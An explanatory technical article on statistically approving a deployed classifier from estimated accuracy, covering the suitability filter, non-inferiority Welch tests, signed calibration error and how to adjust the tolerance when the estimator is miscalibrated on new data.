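# Safety margins for approving deployed models on estimated accuracy

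## Approving a deployed model from estimated accuracy

Organisations usually test a machine-learning classifier once, on examples with known correct answers (labels), then use it on unlabelled data. Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, can fall in the new setting. A credit-risk model trained on limited historical records may do badly on applicants whom those records barely covered, and the lender will then refuse loans it should have made. Comparing the outputs with the correct answers would reveal the fall, but those answers are often unavailable. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) cites a shortage of experts who can label the data, outcomes that nobody can observe (how a patient would have fared under another treatment) and outcomes that arrive much later (whether an offender reoffends).

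A second model, the correctness estimator, estimates the probability that each output of the deployed model is correct. The mean of these probabilities over a population is the estimated accuracy, μ. The organisation tested the deployed model on one population, the source, and now uses it on another, the target. The decision-maker sets a tolerance, m, the largest drop in true accuracy from source to target that they will accept, and approves the model for continued use if μ drops by no more than m. A false approval is one where true accuracy has dropped by more than m.

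### The suitability filter, step by step

The suitability filter, which Pouget and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is a complete procedure of this kind. It involves two parties, who may be the same organisation. The model provider has separate sets of labelled source data for training the model, testing it, and fitting the correctness estimator. The model user has an unlabelled sample of target data. The method assumes that this sample is representative and that neither party is trying to cheat.

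The filter first collects signals from the model's own outputs. In one of the paper's cases, a model classifies satellite images into 62 building and land-use categories. It produces 62 raw numbers (logits) for each image, and a function called softmax turns them into 62 probabilities that add up to one. Pouget and colleagues derive twelve signals from these numbers, including the largest logit, the largest probability, the gap between the two largest logits, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. None of the signals requires a label. Users of the method can add other signals if they are available for each individual output and help predict whether it is correct.

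Next comes the correctness estimator itself, a logistic regression. On the part of the source data set aside for it, the provider knows for every output whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). The regression combines the normalised signals s(x) into one probability:

p(x) = σ(w · s(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The provider chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. More flexible models were not consistently better. The fitted weights can be counterintuitive: on the satellite images, the largest probability received a negative weight, so higher confidence lowered the estimated chance of being right when the other signals were held fixed. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to the largest probability being 1 for most images, which makes it informative only for the rest. The weights are fitted to one held-out source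 sample, so whether they suit any other dataset is an open question.

The estimator then scores every output on the source test set and in the user's sample, and the filter compares the average scores of the two sets. The provider has labels for the test set, so it could use the model's true accuracy there instead of an estimate. Comparing two estimates, however, cancels any error the estimator makes equally on both populations.

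Last, a statistical test compares the two averages. If the test gives enough evidence that the target estimate is no more than m below the source estimate, the filter returns SUITABLE. Otherwise, it returns INCONCLUSIVE.

### Non-inferiority testing

The test belongs to a family that medical statisticians use to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a stated amount. What sets it apart from an ordinary test is the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data speak strongly against it. Ordinarily the null is "no difference". Under that rule a tiny target sample would be the surest way to get a model approved, because a tiny sample rarely detects a difference. Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the other side:

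- Null hypothesis: μ_target < μ_source − m (the model is worse by more than the tolerance).
- Alternative: μ_target ≥ μ_source − m.

Rejecting the null means approving the model, so a false positive is a false approval. The significance level, α, is the highest probability of false approval that the test is designed to allow, commonly 0.05.

Pouget and colleagues use a one-sided Welch's t-test, which copes with two samples of different size and variance. With the signs arranged so that large values favour approval, the statistic is

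t = (mean score on target + m − mean score on source) / √(s²_source / n_source + s²_target / n_target)

where s² is the variance of the scores in a sample and n the number of outputs. Suppose that m is 0.05, that 2,000 source outputs have a mean score of 0.90 and 1,000 target outputs a mean of 0.88, and that the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 in both samples. Then t is about 5.2. The threshold at α = 0.05 is about 1.65, so the verdict is SUITABLE. With only 50 target outputs and the same means, t falls to about 1.4 and the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE.

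Nothing about the model differs between those two cases. INCONCLUSIVE covers both a model that has really deteriorated and a sample too small to settle the matter, and it is a mistake to read it as proof of failure. (Someone who does want to show failure needs a different test, with the hypotheses the other way round.)

Pouget and colleagues describe halving the p-value to make the test one-sided. If the p-value comes from a standard two-sided routine, halving it is correct only when the difference points towards approval. Code that doesn't check the direction will approve a model whose accuracy is far below the tolerated level, because that model's p-value is also very small.

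The guarantee that the false approval rate stays at or below α assumes independent, normally distributed samples. Scores between 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, but the mean of several hundred of them usually comes close. A larger problem is that both hypotheses are about μ, while the decision-maker cares about accuracy. Suppose that in the example above the true accuracy on the source is 0.90, as estimated, but on the target it is 0.80 and the estimator puts it at 0.88. The model has lost ten points, twice the tolerance, yet the filter approves it with t at 5.2. Collecting more unlabelled target data raises t further, which makes the false approval more likely.

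### Calibration, and two ways to measure its failure

Estimated accuracy equals true accuracy when the estimator is well calibrated. That is the case if, among all outputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, about 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. Suppose that somebody later obtained labels for 1,000 target outputs and grouped them by score:

| Estimated probability | Outputs | Observed accuracy | Gap (estimated minus observed) |
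|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

This estimator is overconfident where its scores are high and underconfident where they are low. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary in the literature, does not show the direction of these gaps. It is the average absolute gap between score and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of outputs: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.10.

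The calibration error δ keeps the sign of each group's gap, so gaps in opposite directions cancel: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.20 = +0.04. It also equals estimated accuracy minus true accuracy, here 0.77 − 0.73, which can be computed without groups. A positive δ means that the estimator overestimates accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the two formulas side by side and calls the signed one the calibration gap. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) calls the signed quantity overconfidence and adds it because ECE does not show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough.

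The absolute value of δ never exceeds ECE on the same population. For grouped data, this follows because the absolute value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove it without groups in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Let Q be the score of an output and η(Q) the true frequency of correct outputs among those with that score. The population average of η(Q) is the true accuracy and the average of Q is the estimated accuracy, so the average of η(Q) − Q is −δ. By Jensen's inequality, the absolute value of this average is at most the average of |η(Q) − Q|, which is the calibration error that ECE approximates. The two are equal when η(Q) − Q never changes sign.

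The reverse does not hold, because ECE can be large while δ is zero. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, half the outputs score 1/4 but are correct 3/4 of the time, and the other half score 3/4 but are correct 1/4 of the time. Mean score and accuracy are both 1/2, so δ is 0, while ECE is 1/2.

δ is the relevant measure for approval because the test compares means, so gaps that cancel within a population do not affect the result. Someone who uses the scores to accept or reject individual outputs needs the gaps themselves to be small. δ also needs no grouping, whereas ECE depends on how many groups the analyst chooses, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge about their choice of ten. With a single group, ECE equals the absolute value of δ.

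ECE limits δ only on the population where it was measured, so an ECE of 0.02 on the source does not limit δ on the target. A decision-maker who knew δ on both populations could adjust the tolerance for the difference. Pouget and colleagues' formal definition of calibration error amounts to true minus estimated accuracy, but the lemma that follows, and everything built on it, uses estimated minus true.

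### Why calibration on the source does not carry over

The provider can calibrate the estimator well on the source population because it has labels there. The regression estimates how often outputs with given signals were correct in that population, and this frequency can change even if no individual input becomes harder.

Suppose the estimator assigns a score of 0.90 to a set of photographs. On the source, 80% of them are daytime pictures, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and 20% are night pictures, on which it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches the score exactly. On the target, half the photographs with these signals are night pictures, so accuracy falls to 82.5%. The score stays at 0.90 because the signals do not separate day from night. This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each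 input stays the same, and Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for this kind of shift. They note that an estimator calibrated separately on every relevant subgroup would handle targets made up of those subgroups. They also say that calibration on the target is impossible to ensure without any assumption about how source and target differ.

The error could go in either direction, and a target with more daytime pictures would have produced an underestimate. But there is reason to expect overestimation when accuracy drops. Michael and colleagues asked 11 language models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years of the truth. They took the true probabilities from official life tables, and could make the same task harder or easier by changing the width of the window. With the narrowest window, the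 models stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. With the widest, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by less than accuracy did. Psychologists have long known this "hard-easy effect" in people, and the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If a correctness estimator behaves the same way, a harder target raises δ just when false approval becomes a danger.

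These figures are for models judging their own answers, which differs somewhat from a separate estimator judging another model's outputs. But the suitability filter's estimator shows a similar pattern. Pouget and colleagues compared estimated with true accuracy in 6,300 runs on the satellite images, which differ by year and region. On source test data, the errors centred on zero. On user data, they were often positive and tended to grow as the model's true accuracy fell, though by less than the accuracy fell.

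### Measurements under shift, 2025 and 2026

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE above 55% for uncorrected image classifiers that move from the photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, to sketches of the same kinds of object. The paper's correction often brings this below 15%, which would still be large compared with a tolerance of a few points. Because ECE has no sign, these figures limit the size of δ but don't show its direction.

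Sketches are an extreme case. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary changes, such as new hospital scanners, different staining of tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. The best correction for single models was to mix a few unrelated pictures, photographs of textures, into the calibration data. But on several of the tasks, lower ECE under shift came with higher ECE on the source. This matters in an approval test, which compares both populations, because a correction that improves the target estimate may worsen the source estimate. The provider can check whether the source estimate has worsened, because the source has labels.

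Language models are increasingly used as "judges" that read an answer and output a probability that it is right. Afrin and Shihab tested such judges across eight domains, including school mathematics, code and summaries. In their main experiment, they used eight small open models (1.1 to 7 billion parameters) as judges, fitted corrections to the scores on one domain and applied them to another, for 448 transfers in total. The raw scores had an average ECE of 0.393. Platt scaling, a logistic regression on a single score and so similar to the filter's estimator, reduced this only to 0.371 when fitted on the source domain. In 34% of transfers, it made the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, 1 or 0) worse than no correction did. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter instead of two, did better, with an ECE of 0.281 and a worse Brier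 score in 13% of transfers.

Four stronger judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, started from better raw scores, but Platt scaling from another domain also made their scores worse on average. The same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the study. Each domain had only 40 items, 24 of them for the final test, so individual ECE values are rough and the averages are more reliable than the result of any one transfer.

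Good calibration on familiar data is also a poor guide to which estimator will stay calibrated on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares variants of a method that calibrates language models by how often their repeated answers agree. One variant had low ECE on data like its calibration data, but did worse than the models' raw token probabilities when moved from one mathematics dataset to another. Another variant, with a learned first stage, was more robust. Under a shift in language, the paper's method reached an ECE of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities, so some of the calibration error under shift is avoidable. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tests them on general question sets. ECE improved on two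 of these, GPQA and TriviaQA, compared with the best rival that states its confidence only once. Even so, the paper describes calibration outside the training distribution as still challenging.

Labels can shift as well as inputs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, applied temperature scaling to small language models using ordinary labels, with one answer per example, then tested them on sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them. On one of the two test sets, ECE after scaling was between 0.15 and 0.24. Accuracy on that set was only 50 to 53% with three possible answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the calibration error comes from the disagreement and how much from the models doing badly at the task.

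Signed measurements are rarer, but they are the most useful for approval. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, so δ was about +0.09. The gap varied widely between question sets, with models overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found similar variation using 200 private questions and 15 commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, and slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it could not have known. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. With an estimator like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, having more spatial puzzles in the target than in the source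 would be enough to raise δ.

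## Correcting the tolerance when the calibration error is known

A decision-maker who knows the estimator's error on each population can correct for it by changing only the tolerance in the test. In practice nobody knows the error on the target exactly, so it has to be estimated from labelled cases. The known case comes first because every estimate of the error goes into the same formula.

### Deriving the adjusted tolerance

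Write A for true accuracy. Since δ = μ − A,

A = μ − δ

The decision-maker accepts the model if its true accuracy has dropped by no more than m:

A_target ≥ A_source − m

Replacing each true accuracy with the estimate minus its error gives

μ_target − δ_target ≥ μ_source − δ_source − m

Moving δ_target to the right-hand side gives

μ_target ≥ μ_source − (m + δ_source − δ_target)

This has the same form as the original rule, with a different number in place of m. That number is the adjusted tolerance:

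m' = m + δ_source − δ_target

The safety margin, m − m', is therefore δ_target − δ_source, which is how much more the estimator overestimates the model's accuracy on the target than on the source.

Pouget and colleagues, who give this formula, require both errors to be much smaller than 1 and the scores to have a smooth distribution (a probability density). The algebra above holds without either condition, though a large error makes approval harder. If μ_source is 0.90, δ_source is 0, m is 0.04 and δ_target is 0.20, the target estimate would have to reach 1.06, which is impossible because an estimate cannot exceed 1. Rejection is correct here, because with an overestimate of 0.20 the true accuracy on the target is at most 0.80, below the required 0.86.

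Only the difference between the two errors matters. Suppose the estimator is five points too high on both populations, so it gives 0.95 on a source where true accuracy is 0.90, and 0.88 on a target where true accuracy is 0.83. The estimated and true drops are both 0.07 because the errors cancel, so m' equals m and the test needs no correction.

The adjusted tolerance can be negative. With m = 0.04, δ_source = 0 and δ_target = 0.05, m' is −0.01, so the model is approved only if its estimated accuracy is at least one point higher on the target than on the source. If both estimates were 0.90, the true accuracy would be 0.90 on the source and 0.85 on the target, a loss of five points when only four are allowed. Software that doesn't accept negative tolerances and uses zero instead would approve models that have lost between four and five points.

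If the estimator is too pessimistic on the target, the formula loosens the rule. With δ_target = −0.03 and the other numbers unchanged, m' is 0.07, which is valid if −0.03 is the true error. A cautious decision-maker can cap m' at m. This never adds a false approval, and its only drawback is rejecting some models that should be approved.

### The false-approval guarantee

Pouget and colleagues state the guarantee as Corollary 4.4. Suppose the estimator has calibration errors δ_source and δ_target, and the test uses m' in place of m. If the model's true accuracy on the target is more than m below its true accuracy on the source, the test returns SUITABLE with probability at most α.

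By the derivation above, true accuracy has dropped by more than m exactly when estimated accuracy has dropped by more than m'. When estimated accuracy has dropped by more than m', the non-inferiority test with tolerance m' approves the model with probability at most α. So the probability of a false approval, meaning approval of a model whose true accuracy has dropped by more than m, is also at most α.

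The limit α applies to the probability of approving a model that has deteriorated too far, not to the share of approvals that are wrong. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 checks, 900 on models just past the tolerance and 100 on sound models, and the test approves half of the sound ones. With α at 0.05, the organisation could expect up to 45 false approvals alongside 50 correct ones, so nearly half of its approvals could be wrong even though the test worked as designed.

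### A worked example

A provider tested a model on 5,000 labelled source cases, and the user has 5,000 unlabelled target cases. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 in both samples. The estimated and true accuracy are both 0.90 on the source, but on the target the estimate is 0.88 and the true accuracy is 0.83. The true accuracy has fallen by 0.07, which exceeds the decision-maker's tolerance of 0.04.

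The standard error of the difference between the two average scores is

√(0.15² / 5,000 + 0.15² / 5,000) = 0.003

Without a correction, the test statistic is

t = (0.88 + 0.04 − 0.90) / 0.003 = 6.7

which is far above the threshold of about 1.65 at α = 0.05, and the verdict is SUITABLE. That is a false approval.

The calibration errors are 0 on the source and 0.88 − 0.83 = 0.05 on the target, so m' = 0.04 + 0 − 0.05 = −0.01. The statistic becomes

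t = (0.88 − 0.01 − 0.90) / 0.003 = −10

and the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. The numerator, −0.03, is also what one gets from the true accuracies: 0.83 + 0.04 − 0.90. The correction has put the test back on the quantity that the decision-maker cares about.

The same numbers show how often each rule would approve models with other true losses, if the estimator stayed five points too high on the target:

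| True drop in accuracy | Chance of approval with m = 0.04 | Chance of approval with m' = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.035 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 0.040 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 0.070 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.085 | 51% | under 0.1% |
| 0.090 | 5% | under 0.1% |

The uncorrected test keeps false approvals to 5%, but for a loss of nine points in true accuracy instead of the intended four. In general, a test's effective tolerance for loss in true accuracy is the tolerance applied to the estimates plus δ_target − δ_source. Here that is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09.

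With the correction, the test approves 5% of models that have lost exactly four points, as designed. It also rejects about half of the acceptable models that have lost three and a half points. Larger samples would help the test distinguish between these two groups. To be approved, a model needs a target estimate of at least about 0.915, which is the source estimate of 0.90, plus 0.01 for the negative tolerance, plus 1.65 standard errors.

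### The sign of the calibration error

The formula is only safe if δ means estimated minus true accuracy, and the paper that introduced it gives two versions. Definition 4.1 in the preprint text of Pouget and colleagues says that among outputs with a score of ν, the share of correct ones is ν + ε(ν), and that δ is the average of ε over all the scores. An overconfident estimator has fewer correct outputs than its scores suggest, so ε is negative and so is δ. Averaging both sides of the definition gives

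true accuracy = estimated accuracy + δ

Lemma 4.3, which follows it, gives estimated accuracy minus true accuracy = δ, the opposite sign. Corollary 4.4 rests on the lemma.

In the worked example, somebody who computes δ from the definition gets −0.05 on the target. Putting that into the corollary gives m' = 0.04 + 0 − (−0.05) = 0.09. The correction meant to tighten the rule has loosened it by five points, and the result is worse than making no correction at all:

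| Rule | Tolerance applied to the estimates | t | Verdict | True drop the test really tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.04 | 6.7 | SUITABLE | 0.09 |
| δ as estimated minus true | −0.01 | −10 | INCONCLUSIVE | 0.04 |
| δ as true minus estimated | 0.09 | 23.3 | SUITABLE | 0.14 |

The lemma is the version to follow. Pouget and colleagues later give a formula for measuring the error on labelled data, which subtracts 1 from each score if the output was correct and 0 if it was not, then averages the results. This gives estimated accuracy minus true accuracy, so a practitioner who uses it gets the right answer. Changing the plus sign in Definition 4.1 to a minus would make the whole argument consistent.

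Papers and software may use either convention, so any implementation is worth testing on a simple case first. If the estimator is overconfident on the target and accurate on the source, m' must be smaller than m.

### Running Welch's test with the adjusted tolerance

In Welch's statistic, m' simply takes the place of m. To turn t into a p-value one also needs the degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy the tails of the reference distribution are. Writing v for s² / n in each sample, Welch's formula is

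df = (v_source + v_target)² / (v_source² / (n_source − 1) + v_target² / (n_target − 1))

In the worked example, df is 9,998, so the t-distribution is practically normal. With only 50 target cases and the same spread, df falls to about 50, close to the size of the smaller sample, and the threshold at α = 0.05 rises from 1.65 to 1.68.

The older Student's t-test pools the two variances into one, which can give badly wrong results here. Suppose the source has 5,000 scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the target has 200 with a standard deviation of 0.20 because the estimates are less certain for unfamiliar cases. Welch's standard error is 0.014, but the pooled one is only 0.0076 because the larger, less variable source sample dominates the pooled variance. The pooled test would therefore approve a model exactly at the limit of the tolerance about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The ttest_ind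 function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses the pooled test unless the user sets equal_var=False, while R's t.test uses Welch's version by default.

Pouget and colleagues compute the statistic as source minus target rather than target minus source, so a large negative t favours approval. Anyone who halves a two-sided p-value for a one-sided test should therefore first check that t is negative.

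The worked example shows how much damage halving without that check can do. After the correction t is −10 (or +10 in the paper's notation), strong evidence that the model is worse than the tolerance allows. The two-sided p-value is tiny, and half of it is about 10⁻²³. A program that compares this with 0.05 without looking at the sign returns SUITABLE, so the decision-maker has applied the right correction and still approved the degraded model. The right procedure, for t computed as target minus source, is:

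- if t is positive, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one;
- if t is negative, it is 1 minus half the two-sided one.

Using the software's one-sided test is simpler. In R and SciPy, this means passing the target scores plus m' as the first sample and the source scores as the second, and setting the alternative to "greater".

The results from Pouget and colleagues suggest that their released code handles the direction correctly. In about 8,400 of their runs on the satellite images with the tolerance at zero, the model had lost more than three points of accuracy, and the filter did not return SUITABLE in any of them. Code with the direction wrong would have approved many of those models. A quick test for any other implementation is to give it source scores around 0.90 and target scores around 0.50; if it returns SUITABLE, the direction is wrong.

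### What the guarantee assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the decision-maker knows δ_source and δ_target. An error in either one shifts the real tolerance by the same amount. If the decision-maker in the worked example believed that δ_target was 0.04 instead of 0.05, they would set m' to 0, and the test would actually tolerate a loss of five points. A model that had lost four and a half points would then have a 51% chance of approval, compared with less than 0.1% with the correct value. A one-point mistake matters this much because the standard error of the test is only 0.003. With 50,000 cases in each sample, the standard error would fall below 0.001, and the test would approve the same model almost every time.

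The source error is usually the easier of the two. The filter's correctness estimator is a logistic regression. If it is fitted without a penalty on the constant term, its average score on the fitting data exactly equals the share of correct outputs. The error should therefore be close to zero on fresh data from the same population, and most of the safety margin comes from δ_target. The provider still has to measure δ_source on a separate test set, because it is zero by construction on the fitting data.

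The corollary also assumes that the samples are independent, which is often false for real data. Suppose that each sample of 5,000 satellite images shows 500 places ten times each, and that the scores of images from the same place have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what the formula assumes, so the real standard error is 0.007 instead of 0.003. A model exactly at the limit of the tolerance then has a 24% chance of approval instead of 5%. Averaging the scores within each place first and running the test on the 500 averages removes the problem but reduces the sample size. Overlap between the source and target samples, such as the same customers appearing in both, usually makes the test more cautious, because the chance variations partly cancel in the difference.

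Finally, the theorem behind the corollary assumes normally distributed scores. Approximately normal averages are enough, but a small sample may not provide them, because scores often cluster near 1 with a few very low ones. If 95% of a target's outputs score 0.99 and 5% score 0.20, the average is 0.95, but a sample of 30 contains none of the low scores 21% of the time. In those cases the sample average is 0.99 and the sample variance is zero, so the test leaves almost no margin for sampling error. A model exactly at the limit of the tolerance would therefore be approved at least 21% of the time. With 500 outputs, the chance of missing all the low scores is negligible.

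In their main experiments, Pouget and colleagues left the tolerance unadjusted (m' = m) because a labelled sample from the user may be unavailable or may not represent the deployment data well.

### Using the labels of the source test set

The test set has labels, so the provider can count the correct outputs on it and use the observed accuracy directly. This takes the place of the source estimate minus δ_source, which leaves δ_target as the only calibration error in the formula:

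t = (mean score on target − δ_target + m − observed source accuracy) / √(a(1 − a) / n_source + s²_target / n_target)

Here a is the observed source accuracy, and a(1 − a) is the variance of a quantity that is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. In the worked example this variance is 0.09, four times the variance of the scores. The standard error rises from 0.003 to 0.0047 and t changes from −10 to −6.3, but the verdict is the same.

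The larger standard error is the correct one whenever the provider measures δ_source on that same test set, as Pouget and colleagues suggest. The average score minus the measured error then equals the observed accuracy, so both versions have the same numerator. But the original formula divides by the spread of the scores, which leaves out the chance variation in how many of the 5,000 answers are right. With the numbers of the worked example, a model exactly at the limit of the tolerance would have a 15% chance of approval instead of 5%, even if δ_target were known perfectly.

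A decision-maker may instead treat the observed 0.90 as a fixed benchmark, for example because a contract names that figure. Then there is no uncertainty on the source side, so the first term under the square root drops out. The question also changes slightly, to whether the model's accuracy is within four points of 0.90, and the answer can differ from the first if the test set happened to be easy or hard.

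The observed accuracy is safe to use only if the target estimate is also corrected. The earlier estimator is five points too high on both populations, with estimates of 0.95 and 0.88 and true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.83. Comparing the two estimates gives t = −10 and an INCONCLUSIVE verdict, which is right. If the provider replaces 0.95 with the observed 0.90 but leaves the target estimate alone, the errors no longer cancel. The apparent drop shrinks from seven points to two, t rises to 4.2, and the degraded model is approved.

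## Measuring the calibration error with labelled deployment data

The formula for m' needs the calibration error on the target, which cannot be measured from unlabelled target data. Pouget and colleagues suggest a practice from quality assurance, in which the provider periodically collects a small sample of cases from a prospective user, obtains the true labels, and measures how far off the estimator is on them. The result replaces δ_target in the formula.

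### The plug-in margin

Each case in this labelled deployment sample has a residual, r = p(x) − c, where c is 1 if the deployed model's output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. An output with a score of 0.95 has a residual of −0.05 if it was right and +0.95 if it was wrong. The measured error is the average residual over the n labelled cases:

δ̂ = (1/n) · Σ (p(xᵢ) − cᵢ)

The adjusted tolerance is m' = m + δ_source − δ̂. This is a plug-in margin, which substitutes the estimate δ̂ for the true value and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

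In the running example, the model has lost seven points, the tolerance is four, and the estimator is five points too high on the target only. Suppose the provider labels 200 target cases with an average score of 0.88, and 166 of the outputs are correct. Then δ̂ = 0.88 − 0.83 = 0.05 and m' = −0.01, which is exactly the right value, and the model fails the approval test.

A different sample of 200 cases would have given a different estimate. Residuals vary a lot because an output is either right or wrong, while its score lies in between. When 83% of outputs are correct, c has a variance of 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141. Scores with a standard deviation of 0.15 account for only a small part of this variance, leaving a residual standard deviation of about 0.35. The standard error of δ̂ is therefore 0.35 / √200 = 0.025, so about a third of such samples would give an estimate below 0.025 or above 0.075.

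### How sampling noise undoes the guarantee

The guarantee from Corollary 4.4 holds when the calibration errors are known. Pouget and colleagues use the estimate δ̂ in the same test without allowing for its noise. The following illustrative calculation uses the running example's numbers and is not a result from their paper.

Take a model exactly at the limit, with a true loss of four points. The test approves it if

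mean score on target − δ̂ + m − mean score on source > 1.645 × 0.003 = 0.005

(δ_source is zero here). At the limit, the left-hand side is zero on average. The test takes its standard deviation to be 0.003, which is the noise in the two sets of unlabelled scores. The real standard deviation also includes the noise in δ̂:

√(0.003² + 0.35² / 200) = 0.0249

The chance of exceeding 0.005 is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.005 / 0.0249 = 0.20, which is about 42%. The decision-maker asked for 5%. (A model at the limit has an accuracy of 0.86 and a slightly smaller residual spread, which lowers the figure by only about a point.)

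Collecting more labels helps slowly:

| Labelled target cases | Standard error of δ̂ | False approval at the limit (nominal 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.049 | 46% |
| 200 | 0.025 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 0.002 | 10% |

More unlabelled data raises the false approval rate at the limit towards 50%. It shrinks the 0.003 towards zero, so the test requires less evidence while the noise in δ̂ stays the same. Models well past the limit can also be approved. The model in the running example, with its seven-point loss, has about an 8% chance of approval with a plug-in margin from 200 labels, compared with less than 0.1% when δ_target is known.

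These percentages are averages over all the labelled samples that the provider might have drawn. Once a sample is drawn, it nearly determines whether the test approves a model at the limit. If δ̂ is two points too low, the real tolerance is six points and the test approves almost every model that has lost four, whereas if δ̂ is two points too high, it approves almost none of them. A provider who measures the error once and uses the result for a year therefore repeats the same mistake in every check.

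### An upper confidence bound in place of the estimate

One repair is to replace δ̂ with a value that is probably too high. Let U be an upper confidence bound for δ_target, computed from the labelled sample so that δ_target exceeds U with probability at most γ. The adjusted tolerance is then

m' = m + δ_source − U

A false approval can happen either because the bound fails or even though it holds. The bound fails, leaving U below the true error, with probability at most γ. When the bound holds, the tolerance is no larger than the correct one, so any data that pass the test would also pass it with δ_target known. By Corollary 4.4, a false approval with δ_target known has probability at most α. The probability of a false approval is therefore at most α + γ.

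This union bound does not require the labelled and unlabelled samples to be independent. A decision-maker who wants 5% overall can split it between γ and α in any way. Because the unlabelled scores contribute so little noise in the example, it is better to assign most of the 5% to the labels, say γ = 0.04 and α = 0.01.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the error rate in the same way. Their method combines a few labelled cases with many model predictions. Their first theorem uses one confidence set for the predictions' average error and another for the average prediction, and gives each a share of α. (They write δ for one of these shares, which has nothing to do with calibration error.)

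Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add two error rates in a monitor that runs over time. Their guarantee limits false alarms about a model that is still good enough, but not false approvals, because their test presumes that the model is sound until the data show otherwise. They require some labels at every check because methods without labels need assumptions about calibration that are hard to verify.

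How much U costs depends on the kind of bound. The usual one relies on the average of many residuals being roughly normal:

U = δ̂ + 1.645 × s_r / √n

where s_r is the standard deviation of the residuals and 1.645 corresponds to γ = 0.05. With 200 labels and s_r = 0.35, U lies 0.041 above the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and holds at every sample size. It needs only the range of the residuals, which is 2, because they lie between −1 and 1:

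U = δ̂ + 2 × √(ln(1/γ) / (2n))

For the same sample, this adds an allowance of 0.173. With δ̂ = 0.05, the adjusted tolerance is −0.183, so a model with a source estimate of 0.90 would need a target estimate above 1. The rule is safe, but with 200 labels it cannot approve any model in this example. The provider would need about 3,700 labels to reduce the allowance to 0.04.

The normal bound, however, is unreliable for small samples and very accurate models. Suppose the estimator gives every output a score of 0.99 and the true accuracy is 0.95, so δ_target is +0.04. A sample of 50 labels has a 7.7% chance of containing no wrong output. The measured error is then −0.01 with no spread, so U is also −0.01, and the provider loosens a rule that should be tightened. The bound therefore fails 7.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

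A provider who wants a guarantee that holds exactly at n = 200 may do better to ignore the estimator and use only the labels. Each output is either correct or incorrect, so an exact binomial bound applies. For 166 correct outputs out of 200, it puts the true accuracy above about 0.78 with 95% confidence. That is five points below the observed 0.83, compared with a margin of seventeen points from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the residual. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the labels gives a margin of 0.087, because c has a range of 1 and the residual has a range of 2.

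### One standard error for all the noise

The other repair keeps δ̂ as it is and corrects the denominator of the test. The variances of independent estimates add up, so the noise in the labels becomes a third term:

t = (mean score on target − δ̂ + m + δ_source − mean score on source) / √(s²_source / n_source + s²_target / N + s_r² / n)

Here N is the number of unlabelled target cases and n is the number of labelled ones. In the running example, the denominator rises from 0.003 to 0.0249 and t goes from −10 to −1.2. The verdict is still INCONCLUSIVE, but t now reflects the uncertainty from having only 200 labels. If the provider uses the observed source accuracy instead of the source scores, the denominator is 0.0252, so this choice now makes little difference.

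The formula assumes that the labelled cases are separate from the unlabelled ones. If the provider picked the labelled cases at random from the same 5,000, it can leave them out of the first average. Including them changes little if n is much smaller than N.

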